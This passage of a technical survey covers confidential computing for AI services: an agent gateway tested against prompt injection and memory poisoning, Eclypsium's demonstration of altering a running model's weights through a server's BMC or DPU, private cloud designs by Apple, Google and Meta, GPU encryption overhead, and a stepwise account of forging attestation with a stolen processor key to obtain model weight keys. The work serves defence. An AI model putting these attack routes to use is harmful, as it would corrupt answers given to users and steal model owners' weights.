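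With every check switched on, 58% of attempts to plant false information in the agent's memory still worked, as did 47% of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Signatures and attestation stopped none of these, because the requests came from the right program with the right credentials. With the rules and risk score in use, lowering the risk limit from 75 to 60 blocked 83% of all attacks but also refused 19% of legitimate requests.

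The team also tried a simpler gateway on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. It required every recipient or other destination to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and allowed risky actions such as deletions only if the user had asked for them. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacks the team could judge, and allowed every step of 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks. One attack it missed sent a phishing link to a real colleague, which got through because the destination was legitimate and the gateway didn't examine the message.

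Neither test used a live model. For AgentDojo, the team replayed the benchmark's recorded actions, which shows what the gateway would block if an agent obeyed the attacker, but not how an agent would react to a refusal. The team also simulated the isolation and excluded stolen signing keys and attackers who control the host. The prototype's credentials never expired, so an exact copy of an earlier request would have passed. The tests therefore measure the gateway's decisions but don't cover the break-ins in the first table.

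### Approved software that behaves badly

Attestation identifies software, but it doesn't show that the software will behave well. An inference server's measurement stays the same when someone discovers a bug in it. *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (eSecurity Planet, August 2026) reported a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software that let researchers make lasting changes to a model's behaviour. A verifier that still listed the flawed version as approved would have accepted it.

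Software can also do harm without any change to its code. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The instructions arrived as ordinary input, so measuring the assistant's code would not have revealed them.

The same limit applies to a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A hash of the weights can prove that the server loaded the model the company approved, but it will also match if the company unknowingly approved a misaligned model. Finding the problem requires testing the model's behaviour, and attestation can then show that the server is running the version that passed.

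Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes recording two separate verdicts for each action by an agent, one on whether somebody authorised the action and one on whether the machine was in the state its operator claims. The machine's TPM signs a hash of the action's outcome together with a nonce and the current register values, one of which represents the model.

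Sokolov tried this on a software emulation of a TPM. A changed model measurement produced a mismatch, and the verifier rejected both an old signature and a forged outcome. The test used a placeholder instead of a real model's hash, so it shows only that the protocol works as intended.

Harm can still occur when both verdicts are good. For example, a doctor might authorise a summary, and the approved model, running on an approved machine, might omit the patient's allergy.

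### Changing a model's answers from below

An attacker may want to change a model's answers rather than steal its weights. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research showing how someone who compromised the underlying hardware could do this. NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's own summary in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

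Researchers remotely altered a model's weights in the memory of a running machine. In one example, the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. The researchers' report, as quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), also warns of subtler effects, such as a programming assistant becoming more likely to weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe software component.

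*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that the attack works only if certain security settings are off and the attacker has access to either the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which administrators control a server remotely, or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Under those conditions, the DPU can read and change the machine's memory. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. NVIDIA responded that strong memory protections block this route, which is consistent with the conditions Eclypsium gave.

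Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are a realistic way in for attackers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Eclypsium had earlier warned that a backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could control all the software on it, including the models and their results.

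Eclypsium calls the weakness an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is now producing answers, in a passage quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Ordinary attestation leaves this gap open because, as NVIDIA explains, it is typically a one-time event at start-up. The following answers are inferences from how each check works:

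| Check | Would it reveal altered weights or their cause? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file when the server loads it | No, because the change comes later |
| Launch measurement of the VM | No, for the same reason |
| Signed measurements of BMC and DPU firmware | Yes, if the attacker changed that firmware, but not if he used a stolen administrator password |
| Signed report of the memory-protection settings | It would reveal that the protections were off, but not whether anyone had used the opening |
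| Repeated hashes of the weights in memory | Yes, unless the attacker deceives the checker or restores the weights in time |

NVIDIA already documents a way to fetch signed firmware measurements from its BlueField DPUs over SPDM. Checks on running software are less developed. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a framework from the research organisation MITRE that continuously checks a system's hardware, software images and running state. Intel proposes using Linux's IMA for checks after launch, but IMA hashes files, so it wouldn't detect a change made directly to weights in memory.

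Hashing the weights repeatedly is slow, since a CPU may need minutes for a 100 GB model. In the hospital example, the confidential VM and the GPU's confidential mode should prevent the change.

The company could also send the running model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would catch crude damage like that caused by GPUHammer, an attack in which researchers flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Eclypsium says the attack can cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. But the test would miss a change aimed only at advice about chest pain unless one of the questions was about chest pain.

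## How deployed AI services divide their stacks

Apple, Google and Meta each run a cloud AI service designed to keep users' data secret even from the company. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In June 2025, Meta published the design of Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp, and Google followed in November with Private AI Compute. These companies control the models they run, so the services mainly protect prompts and outputs. NVIDIA has published a design for a different case, in which a company runs its secret model on a customer's machines.

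### One request through each service

Suppose a user asks for a summary of some private messages.

With PCC, the phone gets a short list of servers, which Apple calls nodes. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the phone checks each node's certificate and confirms that its measurements match a release in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can open it. The load balancers that route the request don't have the keys. On each node, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the decryption keys. The node deletes the messages once it has returned the summary. The Secure Enclave also generates a new storage key at every restart and never saves it, so data left on the node's disk becomes unreadable.

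Google's service involves more servers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed it for the security company NCC Group, at Google's request. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. The phone connects to a frontend server in a confidential VM. The phone's software already contains the service's public key, and the private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal key service.
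2. The frontend sends its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the system that manages programs across Google's network, and receives a signed token.
3. Keystore checks the token and uses the private key on the frontend's behalf.
4. The frontend decrypts the messages and passes them over an encrypted connection to an orchestration server. That server chooses a machine with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to run the model.
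5. Another server checks the summary against Google's policies before it returns to the phone.

Each server after the frontend makes its own key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs the public key after checking the server's evidence. The phone therefore relies on Borg Prime to check every server.

WhatsApp checks the hardware evidence itself. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the phone connects to an "orchestrator" in an AMD confidential VM, which makes a new key pair for the connection and returns an attestation report. The phone checks the report and looks for signatures showing that the internet company Cloudflare has logged the software. The orchestrator then checks the VMs that run the models in a similar way and sends them the messages.

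The attestation report includes the phone's nonce and the VM's public key. Sardar and colleagues consider this binding open to relay attacks. Because the key pair is new each time, an attacker would have to steal it while the connection is in use.

| Service | What handles readable text | Main keys | What one compromised server exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own chips | The node's request-handling and inference software | Request keys protected by the Secure Enclave, and a storage key that changes at each restart | Requests that the node processes, and any others encrypted for it |
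| Google | The frontend, orchestration and model servers, plus the server that checks answers | A long-lived key in Keystore, and a key pair that each server makes when it starts | Text passing through that server |
| Meta | The orchestrator and the model VMs | A new key pair for each connection | Messages from every user whose request the VM is handling |

The last column is based on how each service works, not on break-in tests. Meta's orchestrator doesn't store conversations, but the phone resends the conversation history with each request, so an intruder could read earlier messages too.

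Meta's design also lets some text leave its protected VMs. To search the web, the model writes a query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so at most 500 characters can leave this way per prompt. Users can turn web search off.

### Apple's service on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple began running some Private Cloud Compute (PCC) requests on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system built from Intel's TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the original service continues alongside it.

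This version keeps its attested keys in a confidential VM that receives no outside input and is separate from the software that reads prompts. Apple frequently restarts shared inference software to limit how long an intruder there could read prompts. A separate process handles the first, riskiest step of reading data from the network.

For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. An attacker who had stolen an Intel attestation key, for example, would still need to defeat another company's check. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every piece of Google hardware in the service.

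These are Apple's descriptions of its design, and the company said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software for outsiders to inspect.

### Hiding who sent a request

An attacker who can compromise only one server could target a particular person by steering that person's requests to it. All three companies try to prevent this by hiding the sender's identity from the systems that choose a server.

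The phone sends its request through a relay that another company runs. Meta uses Fastly, and Google uses Cloudflare and Fastly. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The AI company receives the request without the address.

The company still needs to know that the request comes from a genuine user. Apple and Google solve this with **blind signatures**, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. Suppose the server's RSA key has public exponent *e*, private exponent *d* and modulus *N*. In simplified form:

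1. The phone turns a random token into a number *m*, picks another random number *r*, and sends `m · rᵉ mod N`.
2. The server checks that the phone is genuine, then raises the number to the power *d*. The result is `mᵈ · r mod N`.
3. The phone divides by *r* (mod *N*) and is left with `mᵈ`, a valid signature on *m*.

When the phone later presents *m* and its signature, the server can confirm that it signed the token but can't tell which phone it signed it for.

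In Apple's service, each phone also encrypts its request for only a few nodes. If the service had 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them, one compromised node could decrypt about 0.5% of requests. The load balancer chooses the nodes, so an attacker who controlled it could try to include the compromised node more often, but wouldn't know whose requests were being diverted. Apple says auditors can check the load balancer's choices statistically.

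The anonymity has limits. Anderson and colleagues found that Google might identify a user by timing, for example if only one phone asked for a token shortly before a request arrived. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents might also stand out. The researchers rated the risk as medium but hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of users makes such matching difficult. Google and a relay company could also identify users by combining their records.

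Meta hides the phone's address while its systems choose a VM. For some features, the phone then connects directly to that VM, which may reveal the phone's address to Meta. By then the choice of VM is fixed. Meta also limits how often a phone can retry, which makes it harder to steer someone to a particular VM by repeatedly breaking the connection.

### Servers without an administrator login

On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in and read a program's memory, including its keys. Apple leaves remote login and debugging tools out of its nodes, and Meta disables remote login to its VMs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises similar restrictions on Google's TPU machines, even in an emergency.

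Engineers still need error logs to find out why a program failed, but those logs can contain users' text. Apple's nodes can send out only logs and statistics in formats that the company has already reviewed. Meta's VMs export only log messages that match an approved list. The list is part of the measured software, so nobody can change it without changing the VM's attestation.

Anderson and colleagues checked what happens when Google's programs crash. Google showed them over a shared screen that three programs saved no copies of their memory, but the crash tool displayed the programs' error messages. Google said it automatically removes user data from these messages. The reviewers had to rely on Google's own tools and couldn't confirm that users' text never reached any other program.

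They also looked at more than 370 internal services that Google's programs were allowed to contact. They found few obvious privacy problems, but Google acknowledges that malicious software could ignore these restrictions. The restrictions are better suited to preventing accidental leaks.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

A dishonest company could show auditors one version of its software and run another. A public log makes this harder. The phone uses a server only if the hash of the server's software is in the log, so the company can't run a secret version without leaving a public record.

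Many such logs use a **Merkle tree**. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes that final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier one can detect the tampering. The phone can check that a log of a million entries includes a particular one by using about 20 hashes, without downloading the whole log.

Apple can't remove a release from its log undetected. Meta's log is simpler and has no Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs each entry with a timestamp and a number that always increases. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025), the Trail of Bits review of Meta's service, notes that this design relies on one central party being honest.

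A matching hash doesn't show that the software is safe, because the company could have logged a version that copies every prompt to another server. What outsiders can examine varies:

| | Apple | Google, November 2025 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Public log | Public list | Log run by Cloudflare |
| Program files | Public, within 90 days | Available to Google and auditors it admits | Available to eligible researchers, sometimes after a delay |
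| Source code | Some security-critical parts public | Auditors reviewed selected parts | Not enough public source to rebuild the VMs in 2025 |

Under Apple's 90-day limit, phones may use software before outsiders can inspect it. The log entry still lets researchers identify later what ran. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download a release, run it on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves.

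Program files are much harder to read than source code, but published source code is useful only if it is the code that the company compiled. Reproducible builds let outsiders check this, but they take extra work. Compiling the same source code twice often produces different files, because the compiler may record the date or process files in a different order. Developers have to prevent such differences and specify the exact version of every tool.

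Hess and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's VMs from public source code. They recommended that Meta publish as much of the code as possible and work towards reproducible builds. They also found three flaws that would have kept researchers from listing all the VM images that handled user data. Meta fixed these flaws before launch.

Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private, but it logs their hashes and says the files contain no executable code. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the instructions tell the model to put private details into its web searches, although users can see each query.

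Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems in Meta's service, eight of them high-severity. By the final review, Meta had fully fixed six of those eight and partly fixed the other two. They also found that the model VMs didn't check their GPUs' attestation reports. In the October 2026 design, a VM shuts down if this check fails.

### A secret model on a customer's machines

Suppose the hospital wants to run the AI company's model in its own data centre. The AI company now has to protect its weights from the hospital's administrators, while the hospital has to give its patient records to software that the AI company supplied. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work like this:

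| Party | Its job | What it shouldn't be able to access |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Encrypts the weights, supplies the VM's contents, decides which software may receive the key | The customer's network, stored data and operating logs |
| Data owner | Decides who may use the model, where data may go and what to log | Unencrypted weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | Runs the machines, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, their keys and the VM's memory |
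| Confidential-computing software provider | Supplies and updates the attestation and start-up software | The weight keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Checks evidence and releases the weight key | Administrator access to the host or VM |

The hospital could be both the data owner and the platform operator. The exception for the software provider weakens the division, because a provider that also runs the key service would write the attestation software and decide whether to accept the evidence that software produces.

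NVIDIA states that the design doesn't protect against a malicious VM from the model owner, a bug in the inference software or a dishonest key-service administrator. But the hospital controls the network around the VM. If it blocks all unnecessary connections, hidden code in the VM would have trouble sending patient records out. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on the permitted connections, logs and measurements without seeing all of each other's source code. It adds that they may still want a source review or a reproducible build for software that handles customers' data.

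### Separate keys for services, but not for every layer

All four designs give different keys to different machines, services or purposes. None of the published descriptions includes a DICE-style chain that gives the kernel and the inference server on one machine separate keys, although some of the chips may use such chains for their own firmware.

Meta comes closest to separating the parts of an AI application. The orchestrator and the models run in separate VMs with their own keys, and each VM's software has its own entries in the log. A phone will accept an orchestrator but refuse to connect directly to a model VM. But inside each VM, the application runs in a container that shares a kernel with the attestation software. An intruder who took over that kernel could read the keys for current connections.

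Google's servers also have separate keys. Keystore prevents an intruder in the frontend from copying the frontend's long-lived key, but the intruder could probably still have Keystore use the key while controlling an approved frontend. Apple's Secure Enclave and Apple's separate key VM on Google Cloud likewise keep keys away from the inference software, which can still read the prompts. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* puts the inference server and the attestation client in the same VM, which also receives the weight key.

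### What one company still controls

For services that run on its own chips, Apple designs the hardware, writes the software, certifies the nodes and makes the phones that check them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. However, Apple has an outside observer monitor its checks on new servers. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined the claims Apple makes in *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) about its controls over the system that sets up those servers.

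Google has similar control, since it makes the TPUs and runs both Borg Prime and Keystore. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the service protects users well against a dishonest employee, but not if Google as a whole decided to expose their data. Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified frontend that copied every request, and only the relays would then help protect users' identities. The reviewers considered this unavoidable, since whoever builds the AI hardware could add a way to extract data from it.

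Meta divides control among more companies. AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, Cloudflare keeps the log and Fastly runs the relay. But Meta has physical access to the machines and writes both the server software and the app that checks it. In 2025, Hess and colleagues found that the app would accept any suitable AMD processor, including one outside Meta's data centres whose keys somebody had extracted. Meta's log now includes the certificates of its authorised processors, so outsiders can see which ones the service may use.

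A government might also force companies to cooperate. Anderson and colleagues thought a court order was the most likely way for Google and a relay company to end up combining their records. A systems architect quoted by InfoQ asked a related question about Apple's move to Google Cloud, which is what happens if a government makes a demand that binds Google but not Apple.

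## What isolation and attestation cost in performance

Encrypting traffic to and between GPUs slows down every request, and a confidential VM takes longer to start than an ordinary one. Producing and checking attestation evidence adds a delay whenever a key service or customer asks for it. Staff also have to look after more keys and keep the lists of approved software up to date. Researchers have measured the slowdown from encryption in much more detail than the other three effects.

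### Eight GPUs with and without encryption

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each workload twice on the same server, with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX, using the same disks and GPUs both times. The confidential features were on for one run and off for the other. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures, though they also published high ones.

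| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The software settings greatly affect how much a company spends on GPUs. A company that needs 100 GPUs in normal mode would need about 103 if it lost 3% of its throughput, but 154 if it lost 35%.

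Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Nearly all the delay comes from communication between the CPU and a GPU or between GPUs. Confidential mode doesn't increase power use, and it takes only about 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB of memory.

### A decode step with 181 commands

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, in rounds called decode steps. During each step, the processor sends the GPU many small commands, such as "multiply these matrices". Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. They attribute the increase to the encrypted command channel.

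They then wrote a program that imitates a decode step in a 36-layer model, with about 181 commands. The extra cost should be about

`181 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,200 microseconds per step`

The program can avoid most of this delay by using a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence of commands once and replays it with a single command. The extra delay of about 12 microseconds then occurs once per step instead of 181 times.

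| How the program sends the commands | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| As one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The extra time per command accounts for only about 60% of the increase of about 3,700 microseconds in the first row. Asad and Grunseid don't explain the rest, but they call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command when the GPU belonged to a group of eight.

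Real inference servers usually can't fit a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a widely used server, splits the step at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at once, its throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The percentage loss is smaller with larger batches, because the GPU does more work per step while the number of commands stays about the same.

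### Copies that hold up the next step

At the end of each step, the server copies the new token from the GPU to the CPU. In normal mode it can prepare the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This idle time caused the 34–39% loss in the first table.

The remedy is to do the copying in a separate thread so that the main program can carry on, as NVIDIA's patches for the inference server SGLang do. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode.

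In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) attribute most of the slowdown to copies rather than commands. They work for Phala, another vendor, and tested NVIDIA's B300, a faster Blackwell GPU. In one test, vLLM lost 26% of its throughput. Almost all the extra time came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. Sending commands one at a time slowed both modes equally, so they concluded that commands weren't the cause.

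In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that both mattered. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in confidential VMs. On B300s, commands took 3.5 times as long in confidential mode, and turning graphs off in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead. The three teams agree that waiting for copies adds a lot of overhead. They disagree about commands, perhaps because they used different models and software versions.

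Because of these waits, a setting that helps in normal mode can hurt in confidential mode. By default, vLLM tries to overlap copying with preparing the next step. Yin and Wang turned this off:

| vLLM setting | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Changing this one setting recovered 57% of the lost throughput.

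### Exchanges between GPUs

When several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to combine their results before starting the next one. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%. The delay for a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then exchange data for all its tokens at once. It matters less when answers are long, because processing the prompt is then a smaller share of the work. With 1,024-token prompts, the eight-GPU server lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs vary by about two percentage points. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, so using more GPUs than a model needs can be wasteful.

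Training involves large exchanges of data at every step, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10–13% slowdown they report for 16-bit numbers to encrypting them. With 8-bit numbers, the GPUs finish their arithmetic sooner, so communication takes up more of each step, and encrypting it made steps 24% longer.

Verma and Drean's results cast some doubt on encryption as the cause. They measured an extra delay of 10–15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell GPUs and 9–13 on the older Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt this traffic. They suspect that set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes the delay. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the switches between GPUs from adding results together, so the GPUs must do it themselves.

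The training runs lost more throughput, between 18% and 32%. The largest losses came with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less computation per step but much of the same communication.

### Why other studies report different losses

The earliest results were encouraging. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Phala took part in that study too.

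Later tests on Hopper GPUs found larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Anonym, a part of Mozilla, compared two models on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Murcia and IBM, tested one H100 that switched between several models and so repeatedly loaded new weights over the encrypted connection.

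NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s with its patched version of SGLang. NVIDIA's headline figure, 98% of normal performance, is near the top of the range of its results.

| Study | GPU | Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Switching between models | 31–41% |
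| NVIDIA | B300 | Large model, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Five tests of vLLM | 1–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Very large model, standard vLLM | 30–48% |

The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput. Wang and colleagues divided by the lower, confidential throughput instead, so they report 17.7% and 21.1% for the same measurements.

Software explains much of the range. Verma and Drean ran one model on a single B300 with three inference servers. Token delay rose by about 1% with the best NVIDIA-tuned server, but much more with standard vLLM.

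The slowdown also depends on batch size. In the eight-GPU test, the delay between tokens rose by 118% with one request at a time and by 49% with 32 requests and longer prompts. A service that answers one question at a time therefore slows down more than one that handles many together.

Larger models usually lose less performance, because the GPU does more arithmetic for each command. On an H200, an improved Hopper GPU, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model in Wang and colleagues' test lost more, but it is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Yin and Wang's tests, such models lost 25–28%, compared with 13–14% for models that use all their parameters.

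Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar systems. They also found that, with Qwen3-30B, the confidential server's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 in normal mode.

Adding another layer of protection inside the VM may have little effect on performance. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attested an AI application separately from its VM and gave it secrets only after both checks had passed. On an H200, the extra layer made no measurable difference to inference speed, but the confidential VM and GPU beneath it added a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64.

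### Starting the VM and loading the weights

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs several AI agents in one AMD confidential VM. The VM took about 18 seconds to start, compared with about 6.5 for an ordinary one. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) reports start-up times of 21 to 46 seconds for three configurations of an older AMD design. Decrypting the VM's disk image caused some of the delay.

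The GPU also needs a reset to switch into confidential mode, and Yin and Wang found that assigning a group of connected GPUs to a VM took another 10 to 20 seconds.

Loading the model can take longer than all of this. vLLM's standard loader needed 287 seconds to put a 59-gibibyte model on a confidential B300. Yin and Wang measured a transfer speed of 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, against 55 in normal mode. At the lower speed, the transfer alone should take about six seconds, so most of the 287 seconds came from the way the loader read and sent the files. Yin and Wang wrote a loader that sends parts of the model in parallel over connections opened in advance, which cut the time to 8.4 seconds.

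This difference matters most to a service that adds servers when demand rises. If a new server takes five minutes to load its model, the company must keep spare servers running.

### Producing evidence and releasing keys

Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest the processor and GPU together, and 0.015 seconds to attest the application. Omega took longer, at 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for an agent. The model probably takes longest because Omega has to hash all its weights. Omega keeps the result, so for later requests it measures only what has changed, such as the user's input and the agent's answer.

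The attestation delay also depends on where the virtual TPM runs. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) found that a virtual TPM inside the confidential VM produced signed evidence about five times as fast as one running on the host.

Attestation at start-up does not slow later prompts, and repeating it can add little overhead. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes machines that attest again about every 72 minutes. If each check stopped the machine for 1.16 seconds, it would lose about 0.03% of its time. Even when run every 15 seconds, the email filter's kernel checks reduced its throughput by only 1.3%.

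Deriving separate keys at boot should add little to these delays, because Caliptra's specification puts its whole DICE chain at under 200 milliseconds. Ferro and colleagues gave no timings for extending such a chain to a VM.

The time for a complete key release is less certain. Asad and Grunseid measured neither attestation nor VM start-up, and Schambach and colleagues installed the decryption key by hand. The key service only unwraps one short key, so attestation and network delays probably account for most of that time.

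Keeping keys at a separate privilege level inside the VM adds a delay each time a program uses one. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured about 10 microseconds to enter a protected part of an AMD confidential VM and another 10 to leave it. This delay is negligible for a signature made once per connection.

### Traffic between machines

The largest services split a model's work across several machines. Some use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, which requires sending large amounts of intermediate data between them. Normally a network card can read this data directly from GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends.

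They didn't measure the resulting delay. A single-machine test by Yin and Wang gives some idea of it, because that test also moved saved prompt data through the processor. Restoring 1.1 gibibytes of this data to the GPU for each request raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. With overlapped scheduling turned off, the wait fell to 413 milliseconds, so careful scheduling might also avoid much of the delay between machines.

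TDISP is meant to provide direct device access, which could remove the detour, but both the GPU and the network card would have to support it.

### Running the service from day to day

In confidential mode, engineers can't use NVIDIA's profiler to see how long each GPU operation takes. NVIDIA disables this feature because the timings could leak secrets. Engineers can still trace CPU activity and measure total throughput.

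The GPU's ordinary event timers also become unreliable and can return negative times. Some inference software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of a calculation, so it may choose a slow one. NVIDIA's patches use a different clock.

Asad and Grunseid also had to reboot between tests, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a faulty state where it appeared fully busy but ran slowly. One early test showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually lost 2%. They describe rebooting as a precaution for clean measurements, not something a deployed service must do. However, an operator who didn't reboot when comparing the two modes could greatly overestimate how much encryption reduces performance.

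Updates need more care than on an ordinary server. In the system that attests every 72 minutes, a VM whose measurements don't match the expected values won't start, and its disk stays encrypted. An operator who installs a new kernel before approving its measurement in the key service would therefore leave the VM unable to start. It is safer to approve the new measurement, update the machines, and then remove the old measurement. The system also requires a VM to keep the same IP address, so moving it to another network could also prevent it from starting.

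An outage at a certificate service can also prevent a restarted server from loading its model. Spectro Cloud sells software that keeps GPU machines in the state attestation requires, which is work that ordinary servers don't need.

The number of values a verifier must accept can grow quickly. During a gradual update, a company might run two versions each of its VM firmware, kernel and start-up files. If the hardware combines all three components into one launch measurement, as SEV-SNP does, the verifier may need to accept eight values. If each component has its own register, the verifier needs six, and the difference grows as the company adds components or versions.

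Separate keys add to this work. In a fleet of 1,000 servers, each with a DICE chain up to the inference server, one kernel update replaces two attestation key pairs per machine, or 2,000 in total, and any service that stores the public keys has to update its copies.

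## Attacks on the hardware that anchors the chain

A key service releases the model's weights after it verifies a report signed by an AMD, Intel or NVIDIA chip. Since 2024, researchers have extracted the signing keys from several processors and made other processors sign false reports. Some of these researchers spent less than $200 on equipment.

### A false machine with a valid signature

An intruder who steals the password to the hospital's database can open that database until somebody changes the password. A stolen attestation key is worth far more. Suppose an attacker buys a server with the same type of processor that the AI company rents and extracts its attestation key. He then switches to an ordinary computer with no protected memory:

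1. He asks the company's KMS for the weight key and receives a nonce.
2. He writes a report that lists the approved measurements and contains a hash of the nonce and his own public key. He signs it with the stolen key.
3. The KMS follows the certificates up to the chip maker, finds nothing wrong, and sends him the weight key, encrypted with his public key.

The attacker hasn't touched any machine that belongs to the company or its provider. He still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but the company encrypted them so that it wouldn't have to trust the storage.

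The attacker can then repeat the exchange while posing as the database tool's VM, so giving the tool its own key doesn't help. The stolen key also works against any other service that accepts this type of processor. In The Hacker News (2025), the researchers behind the WireTap attack say such a key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

### Memory encryption that repeats itself

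Server processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory roughly like this:

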